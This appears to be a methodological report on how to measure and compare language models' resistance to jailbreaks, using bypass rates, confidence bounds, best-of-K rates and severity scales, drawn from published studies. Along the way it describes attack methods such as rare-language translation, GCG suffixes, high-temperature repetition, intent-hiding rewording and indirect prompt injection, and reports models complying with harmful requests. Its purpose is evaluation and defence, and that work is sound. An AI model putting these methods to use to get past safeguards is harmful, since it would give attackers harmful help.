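# Comparing how well AI models resist jailbreaks: probe budgets, repeats and confidence bounds on low bypass rates

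## What a jailbreak survey measures

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop those models from giving some kinds of help, for instance with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. The technical measures they use are called safeguards, and a jailbreak is any technique that gets past them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), lists refusal training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. Developers usually run several safeguards at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains the model for safety, adds classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), controls access, and monitors use offline. OpenAI describes much the same layers around its own models.

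A jailbreak survey uses jailbreak attacks to send harmful requests to several models and compares how often each one complies. The results tend to be presented as a ranking, which people may act on. FAR.AI, for example, suggests that governments could make a minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public procurement. It therefore matters what the testers counted and how much of it they counted.

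### One probe, from request to verdict

The unit of a survey is the probe, a single attempt to get a target to comply with a harmful request, such as a request for a phishing email. The tester applies an attack to the request, which means rewording, wrapping or repeating it so that the model may comply. One published attack translates the request into a language that is rare in the training data, such as Zulu. The target is the model together with its settings and any filters around it. The settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates defences that change the model from defences that sit on top of it. The same model with and without an output filter is two targets, which may well have quite different bypass rates.

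The target replies, the tester translates the reply back into English, and a judge decides whether it gives the harmful help. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. If the verdict is yes, the probe counts as a bypass.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put this chain into symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack $\tau$ turns the request $P$ into $\tau(P)$. The target $L$, with settings $\phi$, gives the reply $R = L(\tau(P); \phi)$. The judge $J(R; P)$ returns 1 for a bypass and 0 otherwise. The judge assesses the reply against the original request $P$, not the disguised version, because a reply can answer the disguised request well and still contain nothing harmful.

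This happens often. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 requests into four such languages and sent them to three openly downloadable models, giving 150 pairs of request and model. Their simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success. It counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. Another judge, a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is, counted 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers read one model's 50 final replies, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, because the model had treated the task as translation. The simplest judge counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't provide the harmful content requested.

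### From verdicts to a rate

With the verdicts in hand, the arithmetic is short. If $n$ probes produce $s$ bypasses, the observed bypass rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s}{n}.$$

Most papers publish an attack success rate (ASR), which Mazeika and colleagues define as the share of attacked requests that draw out the harmful behaviour. Other papers use the same name for a different measure. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any of several attempts at it succeeds, and one of their attacks gets up to 25 replies from the target for each request. Their figure is a best-of-K rate, a share of requests that rises with the number of attempts (K) even if the target doesn't change. In this report, "bypass rate" always means the share of single probes that succeed.

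In 2023 Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that many later papers borrowed, but each group still built its own test around such lists. Mazeika and colleagues looked at ten papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different evaluation set-ups. They also found that the ASR could change by up to 30% depending on where testers cut off the target's reply, a setting that had been neglected. In response, they built HarmBench as a common test with a fixed cut-off length and 510 requests, and used it to compare 18 attack methods and 33 targets. JailbreakBench, published the same year as HarmBench, has 100 requests, of which 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and its predecessor, and 55 are new.

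Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, complained that existing work computed costs and success rates "in incomparable ways". Success rates were hard to compare because research groups had not agreed on what a valid jailbreak is. Some used human labellers, some used rules, and others used models with their own instructions. Query counts are also hard to compare. *JailbreakBench* reports the average number of queries each attack needs, but omits the figure for hand-written attacks and attacks carried over from another model, because it is unclear how to count them. For its strongest attack, it leaves out the queries used to prepare the template, so the attack can appear to need fewer queries than it did. A shared list of requests standardises what to ask for, but the number of attempts, the settings and the judge can still vary unless the benchmark fixes those as well.

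### Why low rates now matter

In 2024 a rough comparison was often good enough, because a difference as large as 90% versus 3% is clear without careful statistics. The strongest attack in JailbreakBench succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama 2 and 78% against GPT-4, while some other attacks on the same models almost always failed.

The best-defended models of 2026 have lower bypass rates. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% per attempt for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. In a public competition in November 2026, the rates of 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. In July 2026, FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its technical report,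 *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that this does not guarantee security. But on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of requests, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

A low success rate can still mean many harmful replies. In the November competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, a total of 157,308.

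Low bypass rates are also much harder to measure accurately, relative to their size. Suppose a survey sends 100 probes, one for each request in JailbreakBench. If the target's true bypass rate is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, a tenth of the true rate. If the true rate is 1%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 1 point, as much as the true rate itself. So a test that could easily rank the models of 2024 may be of little use for finding which of two strong models resists jailbreaks better.

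### Three models, two of them at zero

The example survey has three targets, models A, B and C. All its counts are invented. The testers sent 600 probes each to B and C but only 60 to A, perhaps because access to A was slow or expensive.

| Model | Probes | Bypasses | Observed bypass rate | Place by observed rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0% | joint first |
| B | 600 | 0 | 0% | joint first |
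| C | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | last |

Ranking the models by observed bypass rate puts A and B level and C behind them. This ranking is a bad guide to which model to trust, even though every number in it is correct.

A and B should not be treated as tied. B went through ten times as many attempts as A without a bypass, but dividing by $n$ gives both a rate of zero. There is also little reason to rank A ahead of C. At C's observed rate, 60 probes would produce 0.3 bypasses on average, so if the testers had stopped C's test after 60, they would most likely have recorded zero for C too. C may be last because its test was longer than A's. Ranking models this way gives anyone who wants a good place in the table a reason to test less.

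The comparison between B and C is the fairest, since both had 600 probes. They differ by only three replies, so a significance test is needed to judge whether that is enough to separate them. Gaps in a ranking often fail such a test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

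Lastly, readers may take "0%" to mean that a model cannot be broken. It means that these probes did not break it.

### The true rate and the observed rate

Each observed rate estimates a true rate $p$, the probability that a new probe, made by the same procedure, ends in a bypass. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of models is always a comparison of estimands, with the published rates as evidence about them. On their account, the estimand depends on which requests are of interest, what the attacker may do, and what an ideal judge would count as success. An attacker with a better attack therefore has a different true rate against the same target.

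Chance comes in twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions and writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. For a jailbreak survey, $x_i$ is the chance that request $i$ gets through under the given attack, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular reply, since most targets choose their words partly at random. A different draw of requests would have given a different rate, and so would the same requests on another day. (In practice people write or pick the requests, and nobody draws them from anywhere. The population is a supposition, and one should be more or less comfortable with it depending on how varied the requests are.)

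The simplest model of all this treats the probes as independent trials: the outcome of one says nothing further about the outcome of another once $p$ is known. Requests may differ in difficulty without upsetting this, provided that each probe gets its own random draw. Then the number of bypasses follows the binomial distribution,

$$\Pr(s \text{ bypasses in } n \text{ probes}) = \binom{n}{s} p^s (1-p)^{n-s}.$$

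The factor $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$ is the probability of one particular sequence of bypasses and failures, and $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of such sequences.

Suppose that C's true bypass rate is exactly 0.5%. Surveys of 600 probes would average three bypasses, but only about 22% of them would have exactly three. About 5% would have none, putting C level with B, and about 8% would have six or more, making C's apparent rate at least double its true rate. With 60 probes, C would have no bypasses about 74% of the time ($0.995^{60} \approx 0.74$). A's record is therefore what one would expect from a model no better than C.

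Five probes that use the same request and attack are not fully independent. They tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than five probes with different requests. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. He shows that on one reading test with groups of related questions, the standard error (the typical error in an estimate) was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping as when it treated the questions as independent. Published jailbreak studies still pool repeated answers. For example, *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak results, runs 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and enters all 5,000 runs into its formula for uncertainty. Its intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about requests beyond those 1,000.

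A confidence interval turns the spread of possible counts into a range of plausible true rates. The usual recipe, which Miller gives for tests with many questions, is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}},$$

where the square root is the standard error and 1.96 is the number of standard errors either side of the middle that takes in 95% of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

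The 95% confidence level describes the method used to compute the interval. If many teams ran the same survey on the same target, each with fresh requests and fresh replies, and each computed an interval by a sound method, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside the one interval that a given team publishes. To make that claim about a particular target, the team would need some prior view of how likely different rates are.

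The 95% confidence level also accounts only for sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues are more worried about systematic mismeasurement, and the translation attack shows why. Treating those 150 cases as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 98% around the keyword judge's 96.0%. The interval is narrow, but the other judge's 2.7% falls far outside it. More probes would have narrowed the interval further without improving the keyword judge's ability to recognize a translation.

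The usual method is unreliable at low rates. For C it gives a range from −0.06% to 1.06%, but a bypass rate can't be negative. *The Great Pretender* instead uses the Wilson interval, which remains reliable when the rate is close to 0 or 1, as it often is with a very strong defence. For C the Wilson interval runs from about 0.17% to 1.46%. The upper end is more than eight times the lower, so C's true rate is still quite uncertain even after 600 probes.

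The usual method works even worse for A and B. Because $\hat{p} = 0$, the standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% for both models, as it would after a single failed probe. When no probes succeed, we need an upper bound that depends on how many were run.

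## Deciding which rate to compare

One set of probes yields several bypass rates, and each upper bound applies to only one of them. In an invented survey of a single target, testers try each of 20 attacks once on each of 100 harmful requests in one domain, which makes 2,000 probes. They see 20 bypasses, which fall on only 12 of the requests. The most successful attack accounts for eight of the bypasses. The testers spent $3,000 developing the attacks.

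| Quantity | Value in the example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | 20 of 2,000 probes, or 1% | How many harmful replies will a given number of attempts produce? |
| Best-of-20 rate | 12 of 100 requests, or 12% | How often does an attacker who keeps trying get what they want? |
| Share of attacks that are universal | 0 of 20 | Does one attack open up the whole domain? |
| Expected attempts to a first bypass | 100 | How long does an attacker have to keep trying? |
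| Cost to find a working universal attack | more than $3,000 | What must an attacker invest? |

A paper on this survey could correctly report an "attack success rate" of 1%, 12%, or 8%, where 8% is the result of the best single attack. A reader would learn very little by comparing one of these figures with a different kind of rate for another model. The testers should choose a rate before they send any probes, because the choice determines how many probes they need and what they must record.

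### One attempt or many

The bypass rate is useful to whoever runs the service, because multiplying it by the number of attempts the service receives gives the number of harmful replies it sends, as long as the survey's attempts resemble the real ones. Gray Swan publishes this rate for 54 models, as the chance of a break within one attempt. The rate is an average over the attacks the testers included, so adding attacks that never work lowers it. Ten more such attacks would take the invented target from 1% to 0.67%, even though the target itself hadn't changed.

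An attacker usually wants one particular thing and can ask for it again. The best-of-K rate describes that attacker's prospects, and it is also the figure to look at when deciding how many suspicious attempts an account may make before suspension. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When the attempts are independent, the probability that all $K$ fail is the product $(1-p)^K$. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

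$$\text{best-of-}K = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ = 1%, this gives 9.6% at $K$ = 10 and 63% at $K$ = 100. The result is close to $Kp$ while $Kp$ is small, then flattens out because it can't exceed 100%.

This flattening can hide differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's bypass rate for chemical weapons is 1.4% per attempt, about a quarter of the 5.7% that Gray Swan reports for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Under the formula, these rates become 13% and 44% for ten attempts, and 76% and 99.7% for a hundred. Anyone who saw only the last pair would conclude that both models are easy to break and that the choice between them hardly matters.

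Those conversions assume that all requests are equally hard, which is never quite true. When requests differ in difficulty, the real best-of-K rate is lower than the formula gives from the average $p$, and the ranking of two models can even reverse. Suppose jailbreak attempts against one model always succeed on 2% of requests and never on the others, while attempts against a second model succeed 1% of the time on every request. The first model has the higher single-attempt bypass rate, 2% against 1%, but its best-of-100 rate is still 2%, while the second model's is 63%.

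### Universal attacks, waiting times and costs

When an attacker needs a model's help with several steps to cause harm, a broad jailbreak technique is more likely to cover all of them, as Anthropic points out. The attacker can also give such a technique to people who know nothing about jailbreaking. Developers and governments worried about weapons therefore tend to ask about universal jailbreaks first.

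The share of attacks that are universal is a rather weak statistic, though, because its denominator is the number of attacks the testers happened to try. The share is zero whether testers tried 20 attacks from public forums or specialists searched for months, as long as none of the attacks was universal. Whether an attack counts as universal also depends on $K$, the number of tries allowed per request, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success on each try, whatever the request. With one try per request, it succeeds on about a fifth of requests, far short of the three-quarters threshold that FAR.AI uses. With ten tries per request, it succeeds on about 89% and counts as universal.

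It helps to write down where the maximum goes. Let $r(\tau)$ be the share of requests on which attack $\tau$ succeeds. Then

$$\text{average of } r(\tau) \;\le\; \max_\tau r(\tau) \;\le\; \text{share of requests on which any attack succeeds}.$$

In the invented survey these are 1%, 8% and 12%. The 8% figure applies to an attacker who must use one attack for every request, and the 12% figure to one who may pick a different attack for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers have used the name "Top-1" for both. Chu and colleagues used it for the per-request figure in their comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack used it for the best single attack.

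The middle figure also overstates the attack's success rate if testers choose the winner and score it on the same requests. Suppose 20 attacks all have a true rate of 1% and each gets 100 probes. By luck alone, the best of them has about an 81% chance of showing 3% or more. Testing the winner again on fresh requests removes the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the two procedures as having different estimands, in-sample and transfer.

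The expected number of attempts to a first bypass is for people who design monitoring, since every failed attempt is a chance to notice the attacker. Call it $E$. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability $1-p$ is then back at the start, so $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives

$$E = \frac{1}{p}.$$

At $p$ = 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, but half of all attackers would succeed within 69 and 37% would still have failed after 100. The average is also unusable if any request in the set never gets through, because the expected number of attempts for that request is infinite. A median, or the share of requests broken within a stated number of attempts, is safer to publish.

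None of the quantities so far includes the work of developing the attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares models by the cost of developing an attack that works, and FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that this cost varies more than a hundredfold between models. Of the five quantities, development cost is probably the closest to what a government would want to know, because it covers attackers who search for new attacks as well as those who repeat one. Whether it matters to a given attacker depends on how many harmful replies they want. Suppose, using invented prices, that plain repetition succeeds 1% of the time at five cents an attempt, so that each harmful reply costs $5. A better attack costs $500 to develop and then succeeds half the time, at ten cents a reply. The better attack recovers its development cost after about 102 replies, so plain repetition is cheaper for someone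 who wants only one.

The cost measure also has a weakness, because it depends on the skill of the people searching and the prices they pay. A team that knows effective jailbreak techniques will report a lower cost for breaking the same model than a less skilled team will.

The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, instead measures a "Resilience Gap", which is a model's safety score under normal conditions minus its score under attack. The gap isolates the effect of the attacks, which is useful for developing defences, but it is a poor guide to which model is safer. A model that falls from 95% safe to 85% has a gap of 10 points, twice that of a model that falls from 60% to 55%, even though the first model is safer both with and without attacks.

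For a survey that ranks models, the bypass rate is usually the best starting point, provided the testers record the request, attack and verdict for every probe. Anyone can then work out the best single attack or the share of requests broken, within the attempts made. The bypass rate often can't be recovered from those figures alone. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data from earlier work was not detailed enough to re-analyse.

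### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the estimands. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Conceptual coherence is also necessary, and no amount of data can make up for estimands that aren't comparable.

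They explain this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% survive on the standard one. If the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three, no doctor would accept that the new treatment is better, even if the trial was huge and the difference statistically significant. They argue that the equivalent mistake is common in jailbreak research, though medical researchers would be unlikely to make it.

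They write the three things that an estimand depends on as a threat model, a term from computer security for a description of the attacker one has in mind:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

Here $s$ is the success criterion, meaning an ideal judge's ruling on each reply, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of requests, meaning which kinds come up and how often. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ specify how many attempts the attacker gets, which settings they can change, what they know, and whether they may tune the attack on the target itself or must prepare it on another model. A tester never observes $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$ directly, so they use an actual judge to approximate $s$ and an actual list of requests to approximate $\mathcal{D}$.

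Two rates can then differ in any of the three parts. Comparing one model's rate on chemical weapons with its rate on fraud changes $\mathcal{D}$. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another, since nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests across subjects. The comparison would be reasonable if both lists of requests sampled what users really send, because it would then show which kind of harmful request the model grants more often in practice.

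A comparison can be invalid even when the estimands match. The judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, or the requests may not test what they are meant to test. Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that complying with one would clearly break it, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Many were questions about whether the model *could* do something, not requests to do it. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

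Real attackers don't publish their plans, so it's reasonable to doubt that anyone can specify $\mathcal{D}$ for them. This matters less for a survey that compares models on the same list of requests under the same conditions than for one meant to predict real-world harm. The comparison is still coherent, but it's uncertain how far its results apply to other requests.

### 392 replies against one

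Their main example concerns two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly downloadable model from Meta. Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation and compared it with an established one, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the end of a request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on each request, used the final string to draw one reply from the target, and judged that reply. Generation Exploitation changes the target's sampling settings, such as the temperature. For this attack, they drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated only that one.

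So 0.31 estimates the chance that a single reply is a bypass, and 0.89 approximately estimates the chance that at least one of 392 replies is. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge, rather than the scoring model, pick the reply, the rate rose only modestly. By the best-of-K formula, a request with a 1% chance of a bypass per reply has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 replies. If all requests were equally hard, a 0.56% chance per reply, or about one in 178, would be enough to produce a score of 0.89.

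The two numbers don't show whether GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would count as succeeding on a request if any of 392 strings from its 500 search steps worked.

They also checked where Generation Exploitation's success came from. For each of the same 100 requests, they drew 49 replies under each of the 49 settings on the 7B and 13B versions of the model. The success rate of single replies stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and moved only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one, and with 49 tries many of those succeed at least once.

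Repeating an unmodified request is a hard baseline for jailbreaks to beat. Chu and colleagues tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request, but tried the unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues took the same 160 requests and sent each one, unmodified, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In Chu's comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to mostly agree.

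Llama 2 came out in 2023, and its weaknesses are not evidence about a model released in late 2026, but the arithmetic still applies and matters more now. A rate of 1% can grow sixtyfold with 100 attempts, while a rate of 31% can at most roughly triple, however many attempts the tester allows. If one developer publishes a per-attempt rate for a well-defended model and a competitor publishes a best-of-100 rate, the difference in counting could easily outweigh any difference between the models.

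### What counts as a bypass

Testers need to choose the success criterion $s$ as carefully as the number of attempts. They can set it at roughly three levels of strictness: the model did not refuse, the reply gives useful help with the harmful request, or that help could contribute to serious harm.

Non-refusal is the easiest criterion to judge. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including a test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. For a company choosing a model for a public chatbot, that may be the right thing to measure, since even a useless attempt at a bomb recipe is embarrassing. But a reply can avoid refusing and still give no harmful help, as with the replies that merely translated the request back into English. A refusal-based criterion may also count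 good behaviour as a failure, because some developers now train models to give a safe partial answer where they once trained them to refuse.

Useful help is closer to what most people mean by a jailbreak, and this report uses it to define "bypass". It is harder to apply because usefulness comes in degrees. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, gives each prompt its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply. The answers feed into a risk score out of 100, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 14.09. This grading keeps information that a single verdict loses, but the average is not a rate. A score of 14 could come from a few very dangerous replies or from many slightly careless ones, and for most purposes the first is worse.

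*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, which distinguishes a full answer to a mild request from a vague answer to a very harmful one. It also advises agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. This matters when bypass rates are low, because reclassifying a few replies can change the comparison. In the earlier example, only three bypasses put model C below model B. If the testers chose the criterion after reading those three replies and decided that two were too vague to count, most of the gap would disappear.

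### Rating severity

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use for software flaws, and lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble parts of a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July with detailed scoring rules.

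Anthropic's draft scores jailbreaks on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could come by the technique. Assessors add up the four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. They may raise the result at their discretion but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign level 0.

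Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as severe. The same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A rating like this doesn't fit a bypass rate very well, even though serious harm is what people fear. It applies to a technique, whereas a bypass is a single reply. It also depends on what tools already exist, so surveys from 2026 and 2027 could report different rates for identical replies unless both used the same baseline of existing tools. And it mixes the strength of a model's safeguards with the model's ability. A weak model that answers everything would look safe because it gives an expert attacker no capability gain. That result is right for someone asking how much damage the model could do, but it would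 badly mislead someone asking whether its safeguards work.

A sensible approach is to count an attack as a bypass if the model gives useful help, and to rate the severity of each successful attack. Fixing the criterion before testing leaves less to dispute afterward, though it won't end the arguments. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are.

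### Does red teaming need a rate at all?

Many people who attack models for a living would object to measuring bypass rates at all. Red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, began as a way to find problems. On this view, a single working jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail and how, and the developer can act on it. A rate adds nothing to that and may do harm, because "0.5%" sounds reassuring even though an attacker can reuse the technique that worked. The rate is also hard to interpret, because good red-teamers change their approach after each failure, so their attempts are not a sample from any fixed procedure. If the 2,001st attempt succeeds because the tester learned from 2,000 failures, the attacker's chance of success from then on is much higher than 1 in 2,001.

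Chouldechova and colleagues accept most of this. They exempt red teaming that looks for examples or unforeseen problems, and quote Anthropic's earlier description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can help prepare for quantitative tests. Their conditions apply once someone publishes success rates that others might compare.

Knowing that testers have broken both models doesn't help a buyer choose between them. The models may still differ in how often they fail or how much effort it takes to make them fail, and each of these measures needs a defined estimand. The objection does hold against pooling the results of an open-ended search with those of a fixed test. A bypass from exploratory work belongs in the report as a finding, with a description of the effort behind it. If the testers want it to count towards a rate, they can freeze the attack that produced it and run it on new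 requests against every model in the survey.

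## Giving every model the same test

A fair comparison takes more than running the same frozen attack against every model. Testers also choose the requests and each model's settings, and decide how to count a probe that gets no reply. There is little official guidance on these choices. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST released for comment in early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test advanced AI, excludes safeguard testing. Testers should write down their choices before the first probe, because afterwards they will know which choices favour which models.

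### Which requests to send

A bypass rate is an average over all the requests in a test set, so it depends on the mix of request types. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a survey of 15 models by the network company Cisco, reports that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 61.33% of the time on requests about murder and 3.70% of the time on requests about bomb threats. A test set with equal numbers of the two would give an overall rate of about 33%, while one with nine bomb-threat requests for every murder request would give about 9%.

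Using the same mix for every model removes most of the problem, but some models can't take the whole test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. Three of the 13 models could not process images, so they faced only 29 of the 37 scenarios. The other eight involved operating a computer screen, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest setting, with an attack success rate of 16.2% compared with 8.9% in its next weakest. A fair comparison between Gemini and the three text-only models would use only the 29 scenarios they shared.

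Benchmarks usually fix the mix of prompts by category. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) spreads 342 items over 12 risk categories, and MLCommons spreads 1,200 public prompts over the same number. Equal numbers per category are easy to defend, though they give a request for adult content the same weight as one for a chemical weapon. If testers publish the bypass rate for each category, readers can apply their own weights.

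Duplicate requests unintentionally give some topics more weight in the test. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored the similarity of every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench. At a similarity of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate, and more than 11% had an almost exact copy. HarmBench had less duplication, but at a looser threshold of 0.85, 16% of its requests had a match, compared with 3.5% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Like repeats of a single request, near-identical requests tend to succeed or fail together, so a weakness on their topic counts against a model several times. Merging near-duplicates before the survey avoids this.

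Golchin and Wetter also argue that the requests are too blunt. Few real attackers would announce a harmful purpose with phrases such as "without getting caught". When Golchin and Wetter removed such wording and kept what they considered the same intent, the average success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench. They moved some requests into invented settings such as a game world, so part of the rise may come from requests becoming less harmful. Still, a low rate on bluntly worded requests may mostly show that the target reacts to alarming words.

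Some requests have the opposite fault, because a good model should answer them. Chu and colleagues built a set of 160 requests from five companies' usage policies, with ten in each of 16 categories. The set includes the ten political requests mentioned earlier, only one of which clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that models complied with 31% to 52% of the whole set without any attack, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. One adult-content request is for tips on using dating apps.

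Sending every request without an attack first will expose most of the harmless ones. MLCommons does this because a jailbreak test needs prompts that models normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the hazards, evaluators and grading the same with and without the attack. When a target complies without an attack, someone has to read the request to decide whether it is harmless or the target is badly defended. Harmless requests should be removed for all targets at once. A harmful request that one target answers and the others refuse should stay, because dropping it would hide that target's weakness.

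The testers must also decide whether to publish the requests. Developers can train on a public list, deliberately or not, and a model may then refuse those requests without being safer in general. For much the same reason, NIST started a programme in 2026 that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But readers cannot check private requests. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the faulty items in Chu's set only because Chu's team had published them. A reasonable compromise is to split one pool of requests at random, publish half and test on both halves. If a model does much better on the published half, its developer has probably trained on it.

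### Where the attacks came from

Testers who develop attacks keep the ones that worked, so the model they practised on will look weak. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes another public competition, reports that attacks succeed most often on the model they were designed for. Suppose models A and B are equally hard to break, and an attack works 50% of the time on the model it was made for and 20% of the time on the other. If a survey uses 40 attacks that were all made for A, the success rate is 50% on A and 20% on B. With 20 attacks made for each model, it is 35% on both.

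Leaving out a model's own attacks when scoring it fixes this in the invented example, where both models then score 20%, but not when the models differ in strength. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 attacks, each of which had succeeded against at least one of 13 models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. If testers left out each model's own attacks, Opus 4.5 would be tested only on attacks that had broken weaker models, while the weaker models would still be tested on the ones that had broken Opus 4.5.

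The choice of attacks also affected the ranking. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, by far the highest rate of any model. The re-run attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, less often than against Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

Those results are for hidden instructions, and jailbreaks may transfer differently. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak's success on a new model depends on how strong it was on the original and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Testers often develop attacks on an openly downloadable model because it is cheap and carries no risk of account suspension. Those attacks will probably succeed more often on closely related models than on others.

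### Fixed or adapted attacks

With a fixed common set, every target gets the same attacked requests, word for word, so other people can repeat the test and no target can do badly just because it faced a cleverer attacker. The benchmark in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* works this way, with a standard suite that includes role-playing, misdirection and encoding. Some attacks can't be fixed word for word because a second model writes them during the test. For these, *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the same attacking model, Llama-3.1-8B, against all 49 targets.

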